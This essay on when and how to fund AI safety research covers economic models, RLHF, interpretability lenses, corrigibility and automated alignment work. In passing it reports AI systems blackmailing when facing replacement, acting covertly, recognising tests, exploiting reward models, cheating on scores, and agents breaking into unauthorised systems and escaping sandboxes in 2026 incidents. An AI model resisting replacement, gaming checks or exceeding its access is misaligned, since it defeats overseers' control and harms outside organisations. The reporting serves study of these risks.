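Suppose a company has a person check everything its AI system produces. When the system writes code that would have taken a programmer an hour, checking takes six minutes, or 10 percent of the time the system saved. Later the system does research that would have taken a person a month, or 160 hours, and checking takes 80 hours. The safety tax has risen from 10 to 50 percent, although nobody has become worse at checking. A tool that did half of the checking would only bring it down to 25 percent. So safety research may have to advance faster than capability research to keep the tax constant. The tax could fall if AI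 systems did most of the checking, but then people would need a reason to trust those systems.

Competition affects whether anyone accepts the safety tax. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a strategic model of states that race to deploy risky technology. In the model, a state that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile or far less capable than the leader. A state that is very hostile and close behind the leader is willing to give up some safety for a chance at an advantage. A safety tax that seems acceptable between friendly competitors could therefore be too high in a close and hostile race.

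### If harm becomes clear with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster reveals this at a random date, and some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after evidence that the models harm learning. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

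In their main case, the harm is at least as large as the output of the new technology and grows along with it. A sector should switch when

gain in output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × present value of what the sector would lose

In the numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors that use it can't switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times its output, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 8 percent.

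Companies adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. In the example, they count its square root, so a company whose sector would do damage of four times its output acts as if the damage were twice its output. The table gives the share of sectors that use the new technology, calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's equations.

| Years without a disaster | Best share, 2.6% growth | Companies' choice, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth | Companies' choice, 3.8% growth |
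|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

Except in the early decades, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because it would do more damage and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little. The size of this effect depends heavily on the growth and discount rates. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $500. At 2.6 percent growth, it is $71. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

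The paper supports regulation before anyone has seen harm. The ideal policy is a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. That matters when the most harmful uses are also profitable, as AI-generated disinformation might be for a social media company. A government can instead let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bar the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox.

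They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Waiting therefore reduces output somewhat but does not slow learning. They acknowledge that early use might teach people something, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

### If people learn only through use

Gans assumes the opposite, that nobody finds out whether a technology is harmful until people use it. In this model, scientists can improve either of two AI designs, A and B, which suit different industries and are equally likely to be harmful. If A improves in the first period and B doesn't, more scientists choose A in the second. For example, if a design's chance of success is the square root of its share of scientists, 88 percent of scientists choose A. With that formula, that split is also the best one if neither design can do harm, so the concentration isn't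 a mistake in itself.

Gans finds that if A proves harmful, continuing to research A can be better than switching to B. Suppose every research success adds $100 of benefit and a harmful design does $120 of damage. A has had one success, so using it now loses $20, but a second success would make it worth $80. A first success with B would add $100 but carry a 40 percent chance of the same $120 damage, so it would be worth $52 on average. Research should then favour A. If B had only a 10 percent chance of being harmful, its first success would be worth $88 on average, and research should favour B.

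Doubling down works because the damage stays at $120 while the benefits grow. Fixed damage is doubtful for AI, since a more capable system can probably do more damage. If A's damage were always 1.2 times its benefit, a second success would raise the damage to $240 and the loss to $40. A design whose damage exceeds its benefit would then never be worth using, however good it gets. Gans considers this possibility in an extension.

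Gans also compares four policies for a design that has proved harmful: a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax equal to the damage, and liability for harm after it happens. Each does at least as well as the one before it. The tax in this comparison applies only to known harms. Liability does best because it also makes companies careful with B, which may be harmful but has not been shown to be.

The case for intervening earlier is stronger if researchers can discover harms in the laboratory, because society can then learn about them without suffering them. Bans also become more attractive if the damage is so large that even an improved design isn't worth using. Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Gans includes a version of this limit and still ranks liability first, but only for damage that a good enough design could outweigh. The ranking is therefore a poor fit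 for a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

Neither model includes research that makes a technology less harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting brings only information about the danger, and in Gans's model, scientists can make a harmful design more useful but not safer. Adding safety research to either model would require assuming how much of today's safety knowledge still applies to later systems.

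## Does AI safety research accumulate or go out of date?

Early safety research has a lasting effect only if later researchers can still use the results. In the 2012 climate model, an advance such as a better battery never loses value. AI companies may replace a system within months, so a model of safety knowledge also needs a rate at which old results stop being useful.

Let S be the stock of safety knowledge and C the stock of capability knowledge. From one year to the next,

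S (next year) = S + R + a × S + b × C − d × S

Here R is new research that doesn't build on earlier work, a × S is what past safety research contributes, b × C is what capability research contributes, and d × S is the safety knowledge that goes out of date.

Suppose a team produces a result five years before anyone needs it. Each year, later work adds 15 percent to its value and obsolescence removes 5 percent, for a net gain of 10 percent. When it is needed, the result is worth 1.10^5, or 1.61, times as much as the same result produced at the last moment. If obsolescence removes 30 percent a year instead, the net loss is 15 percent a year, and the result is worth only 0.85^5, or 0.44, times as much. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

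| Obsolescence per year (a = 15%) | Value after 5 years | Value after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% (the rate Aghion and colleagues used for car patents) | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.20 |

A whole field's head start grows or fades at the same rate. Suppose one country begins with 100 more units of safety knowledge than another, and both then do the same new research and get the same help from capability research. After ten years the lead is 259 units if obsolescence is 5 percent and 20 units if it is 30 percent. A late start therefore does permanent harm only if a is at least as large as d. A fading lead can still matter if a dangerous system arrives before it is gone.

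### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices, then trained the robot to do what the network scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

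Two years later, several of the same researchers applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They kept the comparisons and the scoring network, and added a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from how it originally wrote. In 2022, OpenAI used this version of the method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to the original GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. ChatGPT, released later that year, used nearly the same method.

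Researchers then replaced parts of the method. In Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), an AI model guided by written principles makes many of the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (2023) drops the separate scoring network and trains the model directly on the comparisons. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, built on that approach to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert actions became about 30 times rarer but didn't disappear.

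Nobody needs the 2017 robot or its scoring network today, but the idea of learning a goal from comparisons lasted and spread far beyond safety research. A keyword search for human feedback and related methods finds 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

This looks like a large value of a, but companies that wanted better products did much of the later work, and they might have developed the method anyway. If they would have done so by 2020, the value of the safety researchers' early start is the value of having the method three years sooner.

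### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that contains the model's intermediate results. A fixed decoding step then turns the last layer's activation into a score for every word the model could produce next.

In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist applied this decoding step to earlier layers of GPT-2, as if the model had stopped there. This method, known as the logit lens, produces a ranked list of words for each layer. The lists for early layers often make no sense, because those layers represent information differently from the last one. Later researchers added a correction for this.

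| Method | Scores for possible words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | W × h | Applies the model's own decoding step, W, to the activation, h |
| Tuned lens (2023) | W × T × h | Adds a correction for each layer, T, trained to predict the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | W × J × h | Replaces T with J, calculated from the model itself |

The formulas leave out a few minor steps. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). To calculate J, they measure how a tiny change in an activation would affect the model's final activations, at that point in the text and later, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts. The averaging resembles earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used a handful of examples to study how models connect a subject to a fact about it. Gurnee and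 colleagues report that using an average rather than a trained correction made a large difference.

The method already has uses in safety testing. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that the model had identified them as a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to give an AI system unauthorised instructions. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways the test would otherwise have missed.

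They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring networks like those used in training on human feedback. The lens showed "reward" and "bias", even though the model's answers looked normal. Here, an interpretability tool could help find a problem that training on human feedback can cause.

The lenses are still useful partly because the basic design of language models hasn't changed. GPT-2 and today's leading language models are all transformers, so an idea from 2020 still applied in 2026. Older interpretability work carried over less well. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues mapped how an image-recognition network detects curves. Their general approach of tracing a computation through a network carried over to transformers, but the curve detectors themselves don't help anyone read a language model. A new design could make the lenses obsolete in the same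 way.

The Jacobian lens also misses a lot. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of a model's layers, and in its basic form it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word). Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the representations the lens can detect.

Human feedback and interpretability are a biased sample because both succeeded. Any method in use today builds on earlier work that turned out to be useful, so tracing it backwards makes safety research look more durable than it is. We also need to look at early work that little later research has built on.

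### Theories of an ideal agent

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a goal that would make an idealised agent corrigible.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing its job and 0 for being switched off. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. Its designers can remove that reason by also awarding 10 points when someone switches it off, but then the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. It won't repair a broken switch if doing so would lower its score by even a tenth of a point. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

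These results concern agents with an explicit numerical goal. A language model's behaviour comes from the text and feedback in its training, and it has no explicit score for being switched off that someone could edit. The mathematics has therefore found little use in current systems. Its field, agent foundations, accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading AI conferences since 2019. In 2024, MIRI itself moved its main effort from research to communication and policy.

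Defenders reply that this research shouldn't be judged by whether it is used now. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, compared it to working out how orbits behave before anyone tries to fly to the moon. On this view, researchers have to understand the problem in an idealised case before they can solve it in a real machine.

Another reply is that today's methods may stop working. OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. The company wanted to support research that would still matter if the dominant methods failed to scale, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

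The problem has lasted. In stress tests that Anthropic published in 2025, language models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Research on corrigibility continues on a small scale. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a fund for corrigibility research that awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

The early work identified a real problem years before anyone could observe it, but most of its mathematics has not yet been used. The defenders may be right about that mathematics, but their reply is hard to test because someone could give the same reply for almost any unused theory as long as current methods keep working.

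### Results that depend on particular models

Some safety results are only meant to be useful for a short time. A list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards loses most of its value once the company fixes the weakness, but the method for finding such prompts may also work on the next chatbot.

Tests of dangerous abilities become less useful as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. GPT-5.5 completed it 17 days later. If most new models can soon do the same, the institute will need a harder test to tell them apart.

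A more serious problem is that models sometimes recognise the tests. Using another interpretability method, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model that can recognise tests than about an older one that couldn't. Better capabilities made an older safety method less reliable, and newer safety research helped measure the problem.

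Researchers couldn't have studied this problem in 2019, because GPT-2 was too weak to recognise a test. Some safety research can't begin until the systems it concerns exist. The need for these systems also limits who can do the work. BusinessToday reports OpenAI's view that companies with the most advanced models are uniquely placed to do research that needs those models and large amounts of computing power.

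Gurnee and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with large commercial models and don't know whether smaller ones have the same internal structure. Outsiders can partly check such findings on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on one such model. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

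Better models and tools can also make later work more valuable than early work. In the opening example, a result produced five years early was worth 1.61 times as much as the same result produced at the end. But if better tools let a later team produce twice as much for the same money, the later team's work is worth more. The term b × C doesn't capture this, because it adds the same amount of knowledge whenever the safety team starts.

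### How large the field is

Counts of safety research vary widely because the field has no accepted definition, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* explains. The Observatory (ETO) is an American research group that tracks new technologies.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* defines safety fairly narrowly, putting work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3 percent of the total) in 2019 to 999 (8.3 percent) in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

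ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts almost anything related to AI safety or security as safety research. It finds about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research, and that this research grew 312 percent over the period. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. That fits the idea that later research builds on safety work, but citations don't show whether the later research was about safety or whether anyone still uses the results.

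ETO's *AI safety* shows that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024, though American authors still produced more in total.

About 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total for both groups in 2022 was about 400. These estimates cover organisations with a clear focus on AI safety, so they miss many university researchers. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

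Money is growing faster. The table shows Manifund's estimates of how much philanthropic funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | $100 million |
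| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The table excludes most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

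Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure, covering its own commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field. These were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The Alignment Project, a much smaller fund that combines public and private money, has £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

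### Findings and research capacity

Early research can increase a field's research capacity even if its findings go out of date. That capacity consists of trained people, testing software, methods and institutions, which may last longer than the findings. Suppose a team's results are worthless after five years, but the experience makes the team twice as productive. The early start was still useful because it raised R, the amount of new research the team can do.

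Geoffrey Irving, for example, co-wrote the 2019 paper that applied human feedback to GPT-2. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that he leads, to expand rigorous alignment research. The experience people gained from working on GPT-2 is still useful, even though the model is obsolete. The UK AI Security Institute likewise keeps its staff and testing software when one of its tests becomes too easy for new models.

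Training programmes for newcomers are short. Longterm Wiki lists 13 weeks for LASR Labs, six months for Anthropic Fellows, and 12 weeks for MATS, with an optional six-month extension. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 50 participants in one group applied for the extension and 36 got a place, which they used mainly to turn their research into publications.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed former MATS participants and found that 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said the publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and 10 percent said the programme had brought it forward by more than six months. Some participants went on to build institutions. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which later worked with OpenAI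 on covert behaviour, would not exist without MATS.

These are the participants' own judgements, and there is no comparison group. MATS also accepts only about 5 to 10 percent of applicants, according to Longterm Wiki. The evidence therefore suggests that carefully selected people can start publishing within about nine months. It doesn't show how long it takes to train someone who can lead a team. Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers are also scarce.

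Many people start working on AI safety without a dedicated programme. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had such a link. Most of the growth came from other AI researchers, who evidently could move into safety topics quickly. That makes a late start look less harmful, although the count doesn't measure how much each paper reduces serious risks.

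Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It has an interest in defending its rapid spending, but growth figures give the argument some support. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, doubling every 3.6 years, while philanthropic funding may triple in one year. Coefficient Giving also says that its own staff shortage is the main limit on expanding its work.

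Research capacity can also disappear. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team and was an author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, moved to Anthropic and continued his alignment research there.

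## Could AI safety capacity be built later instead?

A charity that expects safety findings to go out of date could save its money and hire researchers when dangerous AI systems are closer. Waiting would do little harm if AI systems could do most of the research by then, or if a visible accident led companies to move staff onto safety quickly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that automated research and moving staff quickly can both work for well-defined tasks, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards) or sealing off a test environment. They work less well for deciding what to measure and judging whether a system is safe.

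### What is worth doing early

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

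Other work is more valuable when done early. Finding out that a field is heading the wrong way saves more effort if people haven't yet spent years on the wrong problem. People trained earlier can use their training for more of their careers. An hour spent recruiting people who then recruit others could produce a hundred hours of later work. However, growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast can make a movement more likely to collapse. Ord guessed that labour spent on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much early on. He recommended favouring such work for a decade and doing more of the research on specific risks afterwards. Some early research would still be useful because it shows whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility.

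This advice assumed a lot of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. The decade he set aside for building the field is now over. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should account for this uncertainty when choosing what mix of work to do.

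### If dangerous AI comes soon

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do specific research early even if AI will probably arrive late. Many other people will have time to work on AI's dangers if it arrives late, but only the people working now can help if it arrives soon. An extra year of work adds more when little other work is being done.

He compared research aimed at human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") with research aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. One extra unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1 divided by the total, which gives

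value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of today's "soon" work / relevance of today's "later" work) × (total work on later / total work on soon)

Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so by these estimates an hour spent preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as an hour spent preparing for later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

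That calculation leaves out growth. In a second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to everything done so far keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on. The comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median estimate was that they had done three times as much on "later" as on the other problem. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes "later" work about one and a half times as valuable as work on the other problem.

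Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs are widely varying guesses by five to eight people. The lowest estimate for total work was 1.4 instead of 10, which would reverse the first result. The probabilities of early and late arrival have probably changed the most since 2015. Someone who now thinks the two equally likely would get 15 from the first model instead of 3.3, with the other estimates unchanged.

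### Work that has to happen in order

Some research has to start early, however many people are available later. Ord explains why with the example of a skyscraper, where builders can't start the tenth floor before they finish the ninth.

Suppose a safety method needs five rounds of testing, and each round takes six months because researchers have to train a model, observe its behavior and redesign the method. The project would take two and a half years. A thousand researchers could try more variants in each round than ten could, and might find a working method sooner, but they would still need the results of one round to design the next. If a government started two years before the deadline, it would be six months short, and more funding couldn't make up the difference.

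Ord is less certain about this factor than about any other he discusses. The business examples he knew of had sequences that lasted a couple of years at most, which would justify starting a few years ahead rather than decades. Training on human feedback took five years to get from simulated robots to InstructGPT, but the researchers also had to wait for better language models, so a larger team in 2017 might not have been much faster.

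### A hundred researcher-years now or a thousand later

In this invented example, a budget buys 100 researcher-years of safety work today. If the funder waits, cheap AI researchers will let the same money buy the equivalent of 1,000. Everyone else will supply another 10,000 later. Let g be the proportion by which the early work raises the productivity of everyone else's later work.

total if the funder waits = 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

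total if the funder spends now = 100 + 10,000 × (1 + g)

Spending now is better if 10,000 × g exceeds 900, which means g must be above 9 percent. If the early findings are useless by then, the 100 no longer counts and the threshold rises to 10 percent.

The field had about 600 people in 2025, so 100 researcher-years is roughly two months of its output. Two months of ordinary research probably won't make all later research 9 percent more productive, but a test that every later team uses might, and so might training the people who will lead those teams. The example supports Ord's advice to concentrate early effort on whatever makes later work better.

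Cheaper AI labour doesn't change the answer much if everyone can buy it, because the answer depends on the funder's share of the later work. If the funder could get 10,000 researcher-years later and others supplied 100,000, the threshold would be 9.9 percent.

The example assumes that the later work happens in time. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous system arrives first, when others have done only 1,000 researcher-years of work. The saved money is then useless, while 100 early researcher-years would have added 10 percent to the total. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the boost that early work must give later research to justify spending now falls from 9 to about 6.4 percent. If the chance of an early arrival is 50 percent, spending now is better even if it does nothing for later research.

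The arithmetic also assumes that researcher-years are interchangeable, that no work has to happen in order, and that early spending neither attracts nor deters other funders. The 1,000 may be the least certain number, because AI systems could be worth thousands of researchers on some safety problems and very few on others.

### Leaving the research to AI

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can take over some safety research. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

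For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained the small model for about half an hour per attempt. They could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. They were scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed on several public benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

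They then asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, to each spend up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. Each person submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the human scores there were easy to beat. Even so, a funder who can get 150 reasonable attempts in two days has less reason to pay people to search for such methods now.

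The agents did depend on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach from 2023, and for power seeking most used direct preference optimisation, also from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. This compares one run of each kind, so it is only suggestive, but g in the example stands for this sort of gain, though here it came from a whole literature rather than from 100 researcher-years. Giving the agents a researcher's new idea to start from made no difference.

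In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This test is closer to the plan of using each AI system to align its successor, but the audit covers only faults that people already knew to look for.

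### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a harder kind of task. They asked it to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about how well developers can control the personas that language models adopt. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

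They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

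Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. The result may not last either. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they didn't, so people's sense of what AI can't do is a poor basis for planning. Still, the two studies used the same model within a few months of each other, and the biggest difference was that one task came with a score to improve.

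Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work and from the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. He expects experiments to be the most natural fit for AI agents. He counts designing the benchmarks as conceptual work and thinks it is often the hardest part of current research. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. People first had to assemble a varied set of benchmarks, and there may be none for new or rare faults.

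A more serious objection is that nobody may notice when automated research goes wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment without any intent to deceive. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in assessing a dangerous AI system may become visible only after a company has deployed the system.

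Correlated errors make this worse. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it passes all three 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each test's failures come from one shared flaw, such as letting the model detect that it is being tested, it passes all three about 5 percent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect research AIs with the same training to share more flaws than human researchers do.

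They argue the point without measuring it, and they acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. That rate is low, but it counts only cheating their monitor could recognise, and the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

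Speed is another limit. The five agents' roughly 150 attempts amount to 30 rounds, which fit into two days because each attempt needs only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. If each round took a week, 30 rounds would take seven months. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers usually get quicker feedback.

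The period in which AI can do safety research but isn't yet dangerous might therefore be short. *AI #193*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reports that Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A funder who waits for cheap AI researchers should at least have the benchmarks, computing power and people to check the results ready.

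### Expanding after an incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies' responses show how fast a developer can add safety capacity when it has a strong reason to.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
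| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test | About a month or less |
| Anthropic froze and rebuilt its system of training environments | About a month, from April |
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From April to early summer for most teams |

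The last two changes came before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how engineers were moved temporarily in August, but this was part of a security effort that began in early April, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Teams returned to their old work once they met set criteria. The transfer therefore isn't an example of expansion after an accident, but it shows that a company can redirect a large group of engineers within months if the new work uses skills they already have.

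Computing power can move even faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes a wider shift of resources towards safety. The incident may not be the only cause, because OpenAI had also found that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically.

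Better-behaved models took longer to develop. In a test OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Writing the test took weeks at most, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits Astra's improved alignment to "several long-running alignment workstreams". OpenAI was testing its own product, but if its explanation is right, a company that had started this work only after the incident would not have had such a model by September.

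Understanding what went wrong is slow too. A month after disclosing its incidents, Anthropic had new barriers in place but still couldn't say how far its models had realised that they were on the real internet. It suspects that part of the cause was flawed training tasks that reward a model for cheating. Anthropic had been building tools to detect such cheating since Claude Sonnet 3.7, several model generations earlier. But by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some human reviewers wrongly dismissed the tools' warnings. Extra engineers can write more detection software, but they need time to learn to judge which warnings are real.

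Anthropic's early effort also illustrates the nearsightedness Ord describes. It strengthened many of the company's systems but did not cover the tests that outside organisations run, where the incidents disclosed in July took place. The company then learned from those incidents where to look.

A fast repair can leave gaps. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its research environments, one of its models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, during the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software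 flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then closed. Automated safety work is most useful in cases like this, where an escape is easy to recognise and the company can repair the weakness and test it again.

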